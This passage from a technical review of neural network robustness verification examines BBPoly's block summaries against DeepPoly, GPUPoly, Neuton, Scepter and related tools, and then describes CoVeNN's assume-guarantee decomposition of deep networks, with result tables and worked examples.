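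The experiments also covered five networks that were smaller or wider than the nine-layer MNIST classifier, where jumps lost most of the proofs. These five are listed as having six layers, which counts only the hidden layers. The output layer is a seventh affine layer, and with σ = 3 it falls into a third block. DeepPoly needs 21 products for such a network, block summaries need 11, and input summaries need 10, so either kind of summary should take about half of DeepPoly's time. The two kinds can give different bounds only in traces that start at the outputs, because no earlier trace crosses more than one finished block.

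On the convolutional networks, BBPoly sometimes verified as many images as DeepPoly and sometimes lost most of the proofs. On the CIFAR-10 network at ε = 0.006, all three methods verified 31 images. DeepPoly took 91 seconds per image, block summaries 42 and input summaries 38. On the largest MNIST network at ε = 0.16, DeepPoly verified 28 images, block summaries 10 and input summaries 6. The times there were 149, 85 and 83 seconds, a smaller proportional saving than on the CIFAR-10 network.

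Neither result is typical of its network. On the CIFAR-10 network, both kinds of summary lost four proofs at ε = 0.004 and three at ε = 0.008, so losing none in between was partly luck. On the MNIST network, block summaries lost none of DeepPoly's 96 proofs at ε = 0.12 and four of 81 at ε = 0.14. For each of the five networks, the table below gives a perturbation size at which block summaries lost the most proofs. Each cell lists the results for DeepPoly, block summaries and input summaries, in that order.

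| Network | ε | Images verified | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 0.025 | 71 / 58 / 55 | 8.8 / 6.7 / 6.7 |
| MNIST, convolutional, 48,064 neurons | 0.12 | 93 / 92 / 91 | 34 / 19 / 18 |
| MNIST, convolutional, 88,544 neurons | 0.16 | 28 / 10 / 6 | 149 / 85 / 83 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 0.0008 | 52 / 46 / 46 | 22.7 / 14.7 / 15.2 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, 62,464 neurons | 0.004 | 46 / 42 / 42 | 90 / 41 / 37 |

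The number of verified images measures precision only roughly. At a small ε, most proofs hold by a wide margin, so looser bounds don't change the count. Many proofs near ε = 0.16 barely succeed, and slightly looser bounds make them fail. On the largest MNIST network, DeepPoly verifies 81 images at ε = 0.14, 28 at ε = 0.16 and none at ε = 0.18. The drop from 28 to 10 is therefore smaller than the drop DeepPoly shows when ε rises from 0.16 to 0.18.

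On the three convolutional networks, the time savings were close to those expected from the product counts. The savings were smaller on the fully connected networks, about a quarter on MNIST and a third on CIFAR-10. One reason is probably that every complete trace ends with a product over the input, which no summary can avoid. For a CIFAR-10 network with 500 neurons per layer, that last product takes about six times as much computation as one between hidden layers, because the input has 3,072 values.

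Differences in hardware and software versions can affect running time more than block summaries do. DeepPoly is part of *ERAN*, ETH Zurich's package of verification tools, whose project page lists the networks that Zhong and colleagues used. The page gives an average of 322 seconds for DeepPoly on the CIFAR-10 convolutional network at ε = 0.006, measured on a 14-core machine. Zhong and colleagues measured 91 seconds for the same analysis, with the same 52% of images verified. The two set-ups differ by a factor of 3.5, while block summaries saved a factor of 2.2, so times are comparable only within one set of experiments.

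### Residual networks with 18 and 34 layers

BBPoly's main purpose was to handle networks too deep for DeepPoly on a CPU. Zhong and colleagues chose three residual networks for CIFAR-10 and set ε to 8/255, or about 0.031. They ran input summaries, and block summaries with a limit of four steps:

| Network | Correctly classified | Verified, block summaries (τ = 4) | Average time | Verified, input summaries | Average time |
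|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkipNet18 | 41 | 35 | 4,027 s | 36 | 1,743 s |
| ResNet18 | 46 | 29 | 3,212 s | 29 | 984 s |
| ResNet34 | 39 | 21 | 2,505 s | 22 | 1,297 s |

DeepPoly didn't finish a single image within three hours. Input summaries took between 16 and 29 minutes on average, so they were at least six times faster than DeepPoly on SkipNet18, eight times on ResNet34 and 11 times on ResNet18. These figures count each of DeepPoly's unfinished runs as three hours.

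Input summaries took 48% to 69% less time than the step-limited block summaries and verified at least as many images, although their lead of one image on two networks is too small to be meaningful. In a plain chain of layers, the two methods need almost the same number of products, so each product must have been faster to compute on average. This is probably because a jump to the input ends at 3,072 values, whereas the layers of ResNet18 have about 31,000 neurons on average.

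Results from the three networks can't confirm that analysis time grows in proportion to depth. ResNet34 has nearly twice as many layers as SkipNet18 and more neurons (967,000 versus 558,000), yet both methods analyzed it faster. Layer widths and the number of unstable neurons evidently matter as well. A clean test would vary depth while keeping width and training the same.

### The 40-hour comparison

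In their abstract, Zhong and colleagues contrast BBPoly's "less than around 1 hour" per image with 40 hours for DeepPoly. But verifying SkipNet18 with block summaries and the step limit took 67 minutes on average. The comparison is based on two DeepPoly runs without a time limit, both on ResNet18.

In one of them, DeepPoly took about 29 hours for an image at ε = 0.002. Input summaries took 22 minutes for the same image and ε, about 79 times faster. This is the only like-for-like time comparison on a residual network.

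The other run took about 41 hours for one image at ε = 8/255. Zhong and colleagues compare this with the average of 3,212 seconds for block summaries with the step limit, a factor of 46. But an average over many images is a poor guide to how long BBPoly would have taken on that image, because a single image can be far from the average. The 22-minute run took a third longer than the average for input summaries at 8/255, even though its ε was almost 16 times smaller and, on the smaller networks, the analysis usually gets slower as ε grows.

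The 79-fold saving can't come from the number of products alone. For a chain of 18 affine layers with σ = 3, DeepPoly needs 153 products and input summaries need 33, less than a fivefold difference. But in a convolutional network, the expressions grow as a trace moves back, so its last steps take the most computation. Input summaries replace all of those steps with one product. That could plausibly explain most of the difference, but Zhong and colleagues didn't break down the running time. One image is enough to conclude that the saving is large, but not that it is 79-fold in general.

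### One measurement of memory

The memory figures also come from a single image, the first in the CIFAR-10 set, analyzed on ResNet18 at ε = 8/255. Peak memory was 20.6 GB with DeepPoly and 11.4 GB with input summaries, a saving of 45%.

Zhong and colleagues read these figures from VmPeak, the Linux counter for a process's peak virtual memory. That total includes program libraries and memory that the process reserved but never used. Another counter, VmHWM, records peak physical memory, which determines whether an analysis fits on a machine.

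The difference between the counters could make the measured saving too low or too high. If 5 GB of each figure was overhead common to both programs, the analysis itself shrank from 15.6 to 6.4 GB, a saving of 59%. If DeepPoly reserved a lot of memory that it never used, the real saving was smaller than measured.

DeepPoly used 20.6 GB of this machine's 64 GB, so it failed on the residual networks because it ran out of time, not memory. Zhong and colleagues point to two other groups whose machines did run out of memory when they used DeepPoly, but they published no memory figures for block summaries.

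### Networks trained to be easy to certify

All three residual networks were trained with DiffAI, which *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks* (Mirman, Singh and Vechev, 2019) extended to networks as deep as ResNet34. During training, DiffAI computes bounds on the network's outputs, much as a verifier does, and adjusts the weights so that more can be proved from the bounds. The finished network suits verifiers that work with approximate bounds.

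*Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2020), the paper on GPUPoly, explains that networks trained to be provably robust have relatively few unstable neurons, and that even imprecise verifiers can prove a lot about them. In its experiments, CROWN-IBP, a faster verifier with looser bounds, verified 5,312 of 9,703 images on a DiffAI-trained MNIST network, compared with 8,809 for GPUPoly. On an MNIST network with ordinary training, CROWN-IBP verified none of 9,844 images, while GPUPoly verified 7,291.

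Block summaries should benefit from DiffAI for the same reason. Jumps lose precision only at unstable neurons, so they lose the least in networks with few such neurons. The results on residual networks are therefore weak evidence of how BBPoly would perform on a deep network with ordinary training.

The convolutional networks in the six-hidden-layer tests apparently had the same advantage. Zhong and colleagues don't label them as DiffAI-trained, but ETH Zurich lists DiffAI as the training method for the networks with exactly these neuron counts. Müller and colleagues describe a network with the same name and size as the largest, ConvSuper, but with normal training. They probably used different weights. GPUPoly, which has the same precision as DeepPoly, verified 90% of the correctly classified images on their ConvSuper at ε = 0.031. DeepPoly verified 97% on the ConvSuper in the BBPoly tests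 at ε = 0.12, a perturbation nearly four times as large. Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce a network that robust.

The nine-layer MNIST network, by contrast, had no defensive training and is the deepest of the non-residual networks. It could have lost so many proofs because of its depth, its training or both. Testing another deep network with ordinary training, or a nine-layer one trained with DiffAI, might settle this, but the experiments include neither.

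ETH Zurich's list had a suitable test case, a second ResNet18 of the same size trained by PGD. This method shows the network adversarially altered images but doesn't optimize any verifier's bounds. The PGD network is also a more useful classifier. Müller and colleagues report that it gets 823 of the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images right, compared with 372 for the DiffAI version. Low accuracy also means that BBPoly's verified shares shrink when measured against all the images. On ResNet34, the 22 verified images are 56% of those the network classified correctly, but only 22% of the total.

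### Comparisons nobody has run

Since DeepPoly finished no residual network in time, Zhong and colleagues had no full-precision result to compare with. Input summaries left 17 of ResNet18's 46 correctly classified images unverified. Some of these may have real attacks, and others may be beyond DeepPoly's bounds even without jumps. The remainder would be the price of the summaries, and the data don't reveal how large it is. (GPUPoly had supplied full-precision results for the same networks and ε, but only as totals over the first 1,000 images.)

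The experiments on residual networks also don't separate the effect of jumping from that of stopping early, because Zhong and colleagues always combined block summaries with a limit of four steps. Running DeepPoly with the same limit would have separated the two. In a plain chain of layers, both methods take almost the same number of products under that limit, so if DeepPoly had verified as many images, the jumps would have added nothing.

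Their evidence that later steps matter less and less comes from much shallower networks. They varied the number of steps on eight non-residual networks with six to nine layers and measured the average width of the ranges computed for the output neurons. But a robustness proof depends on the differences between outputs, which these ranges don't measure. And a 34-layer network is so deep that four steps leave most of it unexplored.

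No independent group appears to have repeated BBPoly's measurements, and no later verifier seems to have adopted its summaries. Zhong and colleagues proposed building block summaries into GPUPoly and using them to shorten the constraints that exact solvers handle, but neither version seems to have appeared. Zhong later worked on other tools and on optimization-based verification on GPUs, and did not publish a second paper on block summaries.

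## Cutting the cost without block summaries

BBPoly's experiments compared block summaries with one CPU implementation of DeepPoly. Other researchers have made the same analysis much faster without jumps, and most of their methods keep DeepPoly's precision.

### GPUPoly

Müller and colleagues first posted GPUPoly in 2020, a year before BBPoly appeared. It keeps DeepPoly's layer-by-layer traces but runs them on a graphics processor (GPU). The traces of different neurons in a layer are independent, so the GPU can compute many of them backward at once, each as one row of a coefficient table.

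GPUPoly also avoids storing most of the zeros that convolutional layers produce. If an expression covers a patch W positions wide, and the trace crosses a layer whose filters are f positions wide and move s positions at a time, the new patch has width

(W − 1)·s + f.

Müller and colleagues call the neurons in this patch a dependence set. GPUPoly computes the patch's size and position in advance, then packs its coefficients into a small dense matrix, which a GPU can multiply quickly. For a 7 × 7 patch in a 32 × 32 layer, it processes 49 positions instead of 1,024, but this advantage shrinks as the patch grows.

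The rest of the speed comes from skipping stable neurons, sometimes before their traces begin. GPUPoly first passes simple ranges forwards through the network. In the example network, this pass gives x7 a range of 0 to 4, so x7 is stable and GPUPoly would trace only x8.

Müller and colleagues state that GPUPoly is as precise as DeepPoly, since every trace still uses the best available ReLU lines. In principle, the two could differ slightly because the stored range of a skipped neuron can stay wider than DeepPoly's, such as 0 to 4 for x7 instead of 0 to 3. This would matter if a later trace reached its tightest bound at that layer.

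The comparison ran DeepPoly on a 14-core CPU and GPUPoly on a V100 GPU, using 500 images for each of six networks. Based on the median times, GPUPoly was between 900 and 1,900 times faster on the three networks with ordinary training. The paper's text gives a maximum speedup of 250 times for these networks, which doesn't match its table. On the three DiffAI networks, GPUPoly was between 22,000 and 68,000 times faster. The larger speedup probably comes from skipping stable neurons, which are more common in DiffAI networks.

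### GPUPoly and BBPoly on residual networks

Müller and colleagues also tested SkipNet18, ResNet18 and ResNet34 with DiffAI training at ε = 8/255. The names, neuron counts, training method and ε all match BBPoly's tests, so these are very probably the same networks. GPUPoly analyzed the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images and BBPoly the first 100. The table gives the images verified out of those that the network classified correctly:

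| Network | GPUPoly | BBPoly, input summaries |
|---|---|---|
| SkipNet18 | 260 of 321 (81%) | 36 of 41 (88%) |
| ResNet18 | 268 of 372 (72%) | 29 of 46 (63%) |
| ResNet34 | 229 of 356 (64%) | 22 of 39 (56%) |
| Total | 757 of 1,049 (72%) | 87 of 126 (69%) |

BBPoly's higher share on SkipNet18 is probably because the first 100 images are easier than the next 900, at least for that network, since jumps are very unlikely to have improved the bounds. Differences of seven to nine percentage points are therefore too small to show how much precision the summaries lost. The totals suggest that the loss on these networks was modest, but confirming this would require running GPUPoly on the same 100 images.

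The times are much further apart. GPUPoly's median time per image was 17 milliseconds on SkipNet18 and ResNet18 and 35 milliseconds on ResNet34, while BBPoly with input summaries averaged between 984 and 1,743 seconds. These figures compare a GPU with a CPU and a median with an average. On DiffAI networks, GPUPoly finishes most images almost immediately but takes orders of magnitude longer on a few, so its average must be well above its median. But even an average a thousand times the median would be only 17 seconds on ResNet18.

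GPUPoly needs many stable neurons to be this fast. On the ResNet18 trained with PGD, its median time was 397 seconds, more than 20,000 times as long as on the DiffAI version, even though ε was only 1/500. It verified 648 of the 823 correctly classified images. A faster method would still be useful for deep networks like this one, trained without DiffAI, but jumps would probably lose the most precision on them.

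### Removing neurons during the trace

Dynamic back-substitution, by Kouvaros and colleagues, extends the idea of skipping stable neurons. At each step of a trace, it tests the traced neurons for stability and removes those it finds stable from the coefficient matrix. The test is the shortcut to the input described earlier, and the method loses no precision.

How much computation this can save depends on how soon neurons drop out. Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons and each trace needs 20 computationally heavy steps. If 800 neurons drop out after the second step, the layer needs 2 × 1,000 + 18 × 200 = 5,600 row updates instead of 20,000.

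The tests also take time. If one test takes as long as one step and 18 steps remain, testing saves time overall only when it removes more than one neuron in 18. Testing after every step could waste time on a network with few stable neurons. Kouvaros and colleagues include a heuristic for applying the method effectively, and they report significantly shorter bound-propagation times on common benchmarks.

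### How many steps are worth taking

Removing stable neurons shortens some traces, while a step limit shortens all of them. Zhong and colleagues based their evidence of diminishing gains on output ranges, not on proofs.

A broader test used Neuton, a compiler for verifiers. The user writes a few dozen lines describing how to bound a single neuron, and Neuton generates code that handles whole layers. Avaljot Singh and colleagues (DeepPoly's first author is a different Singh, Gagandeep) used it to build variants of DeepPoly that stop after p layers of back-substitution. Changing p takes one line of code. They ran the variants on 32 MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, with p ranging from 0 to the full depth.

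On some networks, precision reached its final value at p = 0, so back-substitution did not improve it, while other networks needed the full depth. Where precision levelled off early, stopping at that point cut the running time by a factor of up to 139 without losing any precision.

In six networks chosen as representative, precision usually kept rising with depth after ordinary training but soon levelled off after PGD training. Across all 32 networks, however, the training method didn't predict the useful depth. Choosing p by training method alone could therefore lose proofs or waste time.

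The experiment tested each network at only one ε. A flat curve at that ε may mean that the images are easy to verify, or that DeepPoly can't verify the remaining ones at any depth. A different ε could move the point where precision levels off. The networks also have at most about ten layers, so the results don't show how far back a trace should go in ResNet34.

A verifier that doesn't know the right depth in advance could try every image with a low limit, then repeat the analysis with a higher limit only for the images it failed to verify. Every proof from the first attempt is valid, and if the last attempt goes back to the input, the verifier still finds all of DeepPoly's proofs. This saves time if it verifies enough images early.

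The sweep also helps determine when jumps are useful under a step limit. On a network where precision levels off after two layers, using them to reach further back in the same number of steps does not improve precision.

### SkipPoly and ReuseCert

Singh and colleagues also used Neuton to run two verifiers that change what each bound refers to. Both resemble block summaries, but only one loses precision.

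SkipPoly, their own design, uses back-substitution that refers to neurons two layers back instead of one. If affine and ReLU layers are counted separately, a merged pair can be either affine then ReLU or ReLU then affine, and the order matters.

Suppose the merged step covers a ReLU layer and the affine layer before it. In the example network, the bounds on x5 would then refer directly to the inputs:

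x1 + x2 ≤ x5 ≤ 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1.

The upper bound on x7 = x5 + x6 is still x1 + 2, as in DeepPoly. Each ReLU neuron has a single predecessor, so a step through the ReLU layer alone never combines terms that could cancel. The verifier can therefore merge that step with the next one without losing precision. It still adds up all the contributions of x5 before it chooses a bounding line for x5.

If the merged step covers an affine layer and the ReLU layer before it, the bounds on x7 and x8 refer to x3 and x4. The step is then a small block summary with a ReLU layer inside, and it brings back the conflict over x6 that raised the bound on x11 from 5.5 to 6.

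SkipPoly matched DeepPoly's precision on all 32 networks, as expected from the first arrangement. Singh and colleagues similarly explain that ReLU activations prevent cancellations across layers. Unlike a block summary, SkipPoly's merged step doesn't get longer as blocks grow, but a complete trace still crosses every affine layer, so the work grows with the square of the depth.

SkipPoly was as fast as DeepPoly or faster on 16 of the 32 networks. In the timings for batches of ten images, SkipPoly was faster on 17 of the 18 fully connected networks, but on only three of the 14 convolutional and residual ones. On the nine-layer MNIST network with 200 neurons per layer, SkipPoly took 1.76 seconds per batch and DeepPoly took 2.85. BBPoly's blocks of three cut the time by only 12% on what is very likely the same network, and lost most of the proofs at ε = 0.01.

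On ConvSuper, the largest MNIST network, SkipPoly exceeded the 200-second limit, whereas DeepPoly took 70 seconds. (It is unclear how Singh and colleagues compared the precision of the two on this network.) Convolutions may be slower to verify this way because merging the ReLU slopes into the filter weights makes the weights different at every position. Without merging, every position in a layer uses the same weights, which a verifier can store once.

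ReuseCert, an earlier design that nobody had previously run on real networks, is closer to BBPoly. It stores the expressions that back-substitution produces and reuses them at later layers. As specified, it carries each expression back to the start of the network, then bounds a ReLU neuron using the stored expression for its predecessor. This closely resembles input summaries with one affine layer per block.

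ReuseCert was faster than DeepPoly on 24 of the 32 networks, but its mean precision was 53%, compared with 74% for DeepPoly. This is independent evidence that using stored bounds over the input can lose many proofs. Larger blocks should lose fewer, as they did in BBPoly's tests.

### The same analysis in faster code

The software matters at least as much as these changes to the algorithm. Neuton stores coefficients in blocks that match the network's layers, with compact forms for convolutions and ReLU layers. When it ran DeepPoly on a CPU, it was on average 13 times faster than ERAN, the package BBPoly builds on, across the 17 networks that ERAN finished within 200 seconds.

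Three of Neuton's test networks appear to be ones that BBPoly's authors used. The table gives seconds per image, dividing Neuton's time for a batch by the number of images in it:

| Network | DeepPoly in BBPoly's tests | Block summaries | DeepPoly in Neuton |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, nine layers | 3.6 (ε = 0.01) | 3.2 | 0.06 (ε = 0.004) |
| MNIST, ConvSuper | 149 (ε = 0.16) | 85 | 7.1 (ε = 0.14) |
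| CIFAR-10, ConvBig | 90 (ε = 0.004) | 41 | 5.2 (ε = 0.002) |

Neuton's tests used smaller perturbations, which usually make the analysis faster, and processed many images together, but they ran on four processor cores, while BBPoly's machine had 24. Better code evidently saved far more time here than block summaries did, without any loss of precision. auto_LiRPA ran DeepPoly faster than Neuton did on all three networks.

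Scepter builds on Neuton and removes another kind of repeated work. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks*, point out that at each step a verifier works out which blocks of coefficients to multiply and how to store the result, and also does the arithmetic. The first task usually depends only on the network's architecture. For example, two one-dimensional convolutions with filters of width three produce expressions that cover five positions, whatever the weights and the image.

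Scepter makes these decisions once for each architecture, before it has any weights or input region. It runs the whole analysis symbolically, works out the shape of every intermediate table and writes the arithmetic as a program. That program runs on a GPU with far fewer pauses while the CPU determines the next step. Users can rerun it with new weights, images and perturbation sizes, as long as the architecture and batch size stay the same.

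Singh and colleagues prove that, in exact arithmetic, Scepter's program computes the same bounds as the general verifier, but the proof doesn't cover rounding. GPUPoly accounts for rounding, which more than doubles the operations it performs, so this difference may explain part of Scepter's lead over GPUPoly.

They tested Scepter on an A100 GPU with 44 networks. The table shows how many times faster it ran DeepPoly than three other tools did, as geometric means over the networks that both tools completed:

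| Neurons in the network | Over auto_LiRPA | Over GPUPoly | Over Neuton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 | 8.5 | 6.0 | 32.0 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 2.9 | 6.6 | 25.8 |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 2.0 | 9.3 | 30.7 |

Scepter's speed advantage over auto_LiRPA shrinks as networks grow, presumably because arithmetic takes up more of the running time in large networks, leaving Scepter fewer other delays to remove. On CPUs, Scepter ran DeepPoly 87 times faster than ERAN.

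Scepter also completed DeepPoly on larger networks, including ResNet50, with 2.9 million neurons, and VGG-16, with 13.6 million. No other DeepPoly implementation completed a network larger than ResNet34, although GPUPoly completed ResNet50 when it skipped the traces of stable neurons. This shortcut therefore remains useful at this size.

Stored bounds over the input didn't scale as far. Scepter completed ReuseCert on ResNet50 but not on VGG-16, where DeepPoly succeeded. A likely reason is the size of VGG-16's input, which is a 224 × 224 colour photograph. Input summaries would have the same difficulty with an input that large.

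Scepter's reuse is especially helpful in branch-and-bound because its program, unlike a block summary, works unchanged for every piece of a split region with no loss of tightness. In a test on 80 stability properties of a neural network quadrotor controller, input splitting with Scepter proved all 80 within 19 seconds each, while the same procedure with auto_LiRPA proved 12 within 25 seconds each.

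### Combining these methods with block summaries

A jump is a matrix product, so it would run well on a GPU. But in convolutional networks, it can take more arithmetic than the layers it replaces.

Take a block of three convolutional layers with 3 × 3 filters, a stride of 1 and the same number of channels throughout. A trace arrives with an expression over a patch W positions wide. Crossing the layers one at a time takes 9·(W² + (W + 2)² + (W + 4)²) multiplications for each pair of channels. Each neuron's summary covers a 7 × 7 patch, so the jump takes 49·W²:

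| Patch width W | Three separate layers | One jump |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 315 | 49 |
| 7 | 2,259 | 2,401 |
| 15 | 7,875 | 11,025 |

The jump helps only while the patch is narrow. BBPoly's block summaries still halved the running time on a convolutional network, but that network also had fully connected layers, and taking fewer steps would also reduce other overhead in ERAN's code.

Block summaries can also take a lot of memory. If the layers have 64 channels and 32 × 32 positions, a summary of this block has about 411 million coefficients, or 1.6 gigabytes, while the filters of all three layers have about 111,000 weights. Deleting the inner layers saved memory in BBPoly because the CPU version of DeepPoly stored their bounds neuron by neuron. A tool that stores only the filters would save little memory by deleting the inner layers.

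Input summaries fit GPUs better when the images are small. In the same network, each neuron at the end of the second block depends on a 13 × 13 patch of the image with three colour values per pixel, which makes 507 coefficients, compared with 3,136 in a block summary. Scepter's approach would also suit input summaries, because the shape of a summary depends only on the architecture. ReuseCert, a closely related method, ran 12 times faster in Scepter than in Neuton.

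Skipping stable neurons works with either kind of summary. A verifier can drop their rows before a jump. The summary needs no entry for a neuron whose ReLU output is always zero, but it still needs one for a neuron that is always active, because later traces pass through it.

The verifier could also use a jump to the input only to test whether a neuron is stable, as in dynamic back-substitution. This keeps DeepPoly's precision, but the verifier can no longer delete the layers inside a block and must still run a full trace for every neuron the test leaves undecided.

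## Verifying each block as a separate problem

Block summaries and GPU code both speed up a single analysis that spans the whole network. Cutting the network in two also lets the verifier handle each part separately. It first proves that the first part's outputs always stay in some set, then proves the property for the second part for every input in that set. It never needs to hold both parts in memory at once, and it can use any sound method on each.

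### The assume-guarantee rule

Write ⟨A, N, G⟩ for the claim that every input of N that satisfies A leads to an output that satisfies G. Suppose a network runs N₁ and then N₂, and let I be a set of values at the cut between them. The rule is:

if ⟨A, N₁, I⟩ and ⟨I, N₂, G⟩ both hold, then ⟨A, N₂ ∘ N₁, G⟩ holds.

This is called assume-guarantee reasoning because the first part guarantees I and the second part assumes it. For more than four decades, researchers have studied such methods for programs and other large systems.

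The rule is sound because the first proof shows that every input satisfying A produces values in I at the cut, and the second shows that every point in I leads to an output satisfying G. Every input satisfying A therefore produces an output satisfying G. With more than two parts, the same argument applies from each cut to the next.

The proof is still correct if the set I is larger than necessary. But if the second proof fails, the network may still satisfy the property, because the failure may come from a point in I that no input reaches.

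Cutting the network can save a lot of work when a verifier has to split on unstable neurons. Forty unstable neurons have up to 2⁴⁰ combinations of active and inactive states, about a trillion. Cutting the network into two parts with 20 unstable neurons each leaves up to about a million combinations per part. The first part needs a separate proof for each side of the set I, but even 200 such proofs would cover only about 200 million combinations.

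Fischer and colleagues use the same rule in their templates. They store the second proof and repeat only the first for each new region.

### A box at x7 and x8

Cutting the example network after x7 and x8 leaves a second part that computes x11 = ReLU(x7) + ReLU(x8) + 1. DeepPoly's ranges, 0 to 3 for x7 and −2 to 2 for x8, form a rectangular set, or box. On this box, x11 is at most 3 + 2 + 1 = 6.

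This is no better than BBPoly's result after a jump, and it can't prove the specification x11 ≤ 5.7. BBPoly already uses these ranges whenever a trace reaches x7 and x8. The cut helps only if the verifier does more work on the first part to make the box smaller.

The first part has only two ReLU neurons, so the verifier can check every combination of active and inactive neurons and find the true range of x7, which is 0 to 2. With the smaller box, x11 is at most 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. This is the exact maximum, and it proves x11 ≤ 5.7. An ordinary trace through the uncut network gives a looser upper bound of 5.5, even though it keeps more information about how x7 and x8 depend on the inputs.

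BBPoly could use the tighter range too. Its upper bound on x11 in terms of x7 and x8 is x7 + 0.5·x8 + 2, which is also at most 5 on the smaller box.

### What a box loses

A box treats the neurons at the cut as independent, but in the example they aren't. Since x7 = x5 + x6 and x8 = x5 − x6, and neither x5 nor x6 is negative, x8 lies between −x7 and x7. The pairs (x7, x8) the network can produce fill a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (2, 2) and (2, −2). The smallest box around this triangle has twice its area.

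Suppose a later neuron computes x8 − x7. This equals −2·x6, so it is never positive. But the box includes the point x7 = 0, x8 = 2, where the difference is 2. The ranges are already exact, so no further tightening can remove that point.

A block summary relates x7 and x8 to the inputs, but only through loose linear bounds. Its upper bound on x8 − x7 is −2.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 + 1, which can reach 5 and is looser here than the bound from the box.

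The relation is better at x5 and x6. Its linear bounds over the inputs give x7 ≤ 3, whereas a box allows x7 to reach 4, and the ranges of x5 and x6 can't be tightened. A relation helps when later layers combine neurons that depend on the same inputs, while a box helps when the verifier can find much tighter ranges than its linear bounds provide.

The rule also allows sets other than boxes. The inequalities x7 ≤ 2, x8 ≤ x7 and −x8 ≤ x7 describe the triangle exactly, and with them the verifier could prove that x8 − x7 is never positive. For a cut with thousands of neurons, however, it would have to find useful inequalities among a huge number of candidates, and the verifier for the second part would have to accept such a set as its input region.

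A box takes far less memory than a block summary. For 10,000 neurons at the cut, a box has 20,000 numbers, while a block summary over another layer of that size has about 200 million coefficients.

### How CoVeNN chooses its cuts and boxes

*Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong, Shriver and colleagues, 2025) applies the rule to deep networks. The paper, presented at the NeurIPS conference, describes CoVeNN, a tool that calls an existing verifier for every proof. Duong and colleagues tested it with α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. The code is now part of the NeuralSAT project.

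CoVeNN decides for itself how many parts to make. It prefers cuts that:

- fall at the input of a layer, because existing verifiers handle such parts well
- pass through as few values as possible, which keeps the box small
- come late in the network, which makes the box more precise
- leave parts as large as the underlying verifier can handle, so that there are fewer of them

In a residual network, the second preference favours cuts between residual blocks, because a cut inside a block would also have to include the values on the skip connection.

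The verifier then computes a box at each cut, starting each part from the box before it. If the bounds on the last part already prove the property, CoVeNN stops. Otherwise, it tries to shrink the boxes:

1. It searches for extreme values of each neuron at the cut, using gradients to choose inputs from the part's input box. The neuron can reach these values within that part, so a valid range must include them.
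2. It guesses a new range between the values it found and the current bounds. For an upper bound, the guess is U_found + F·(U_current − U_found), where F is a fixed fraction.
3. It picks the P neurons with the widest ranges and asks the verifier to prove the guessed bounds for them.
4. If the verifier can't prove a guess, CoVeNN uses the best bound that it did prove.
5. After going through all the earlier parts this way, it tries the last part again with the smaller boxes.

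In the example network, the search would find x7 = 2, and the current upper bound is 3. With F = 1/2, CoVeNN would guess x7 ≤ 2.5. Splitting the input region into three pieces, as in the branch-and-bound example, proves this guess and gives x11 ≤ 5.5, which is enough to prove x11 ≤ 5.7 without finding the exact range of x7.

With F = 1/3, the guess would be x7 ≤ 2⅓. The worst bound on the three pieces is 2.4, so the guess fails if the verifier stops at those pieces. CoVeNN would then use x7 ≤ 2.4, which still gives x11 ≤ 5.4. A failed guess is still useful, and it never makes the result unsound because only proved bounds go into the box.

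The choice of neurons in step 3 is less convincing. If P were 1, CoVeNN would pick x8, because its range is wider than that of x7. But the range of x8 is already exact, so the round would achieve nothing. A better rule would be based on how much each range could shrink and how much the property depends on it. Duong and colleagues plan to use counterexamples from the later part to find the neurons that matter.

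CoVeNN uses only boxes. In their slides, Duong and colleagues mention the advantage that ranges work with any activation function, not only ReLU.

### When refinement fails

In the main experiments, CoVeNN repeats the refinement for at most four rounds or one hour per property. If it still has no proof, it returns "unknown". This may be because the property is false, because the boxes are looser than they need to be, or because even the smallest boxes are too imprecise to prove it.

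CoVeNN never reports a counterexample. The underlying verifier may find a point in the last box where the property fails, but CoVeNN doesn't check whether any input to the full network produces that point. It is therefore incomplete even when it calls a complete verifier.

### Memory as residual blocks are added

Duong and colleagues developed CoVeNN mainly because verifiers run out of GPU memory on deep networks. To measure this, they trained residual networks with 3 to 36 residual blocks on CIFAR-10 and generated ten robustness properties for each. The GPU had 24 GB of memory. The table gives the number of properties proved out of ten, with CoVeNN calling NeuralSAT:

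| Residual blocks | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | CoVeNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 9 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 12 | out of memory | out of memory | 7 |
| 18 | out of memory | out of memory | 8 |
| 36 | out of memory | out of memory | 6 |

The table shows that both standalone verifiers finished every problem up to nine blocks and proved between five and nine of the ten properties. The paper's introduction, however, says that they verify every problem up to that size. From 12 blocks on, both ran out of memory on all ten properties.

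CoVeNN's memory use stayed within the GPU's limit up to 36 blocks, although the paper shows the amounts only in a graph. The number of proofs doesn't fall steadily with depth, probably because the properties differ from network to network and some are easier to prove.

Moving the standalone verifiers to the CPU, where they had 128 GB of main memory available, didn't help. On the properties that had exhausted the GPU's memory, either the operating system stopped the verifiers or a single pass of bound computation took more than 30 minutes.

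### Seven networks and 140 properties

The main experiment used four residual networks and three variational autoencoders (VAEs), with 20 properties for each network. A VAE compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it. For the VAEs, the property was that the reconstruction stays close to the original image when the input changes slightly. The table gives the number of properties proved out of 20. "Parts" is the number of parts CoVeNN split the network into, and one part means it made no cut.

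| Network | Layers | Parts | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | CoVeNN, no refinement | CoVeNN with α,β-CROWN | CoVeNN with NeuralSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE, base | 20 | 1–2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 20 |
| VAE, wide | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| VAE, deep | 28 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| ResNet, 6 blocks | 20 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 11 | 10 | 11 |
| ResNet, 12 blocks | 38 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
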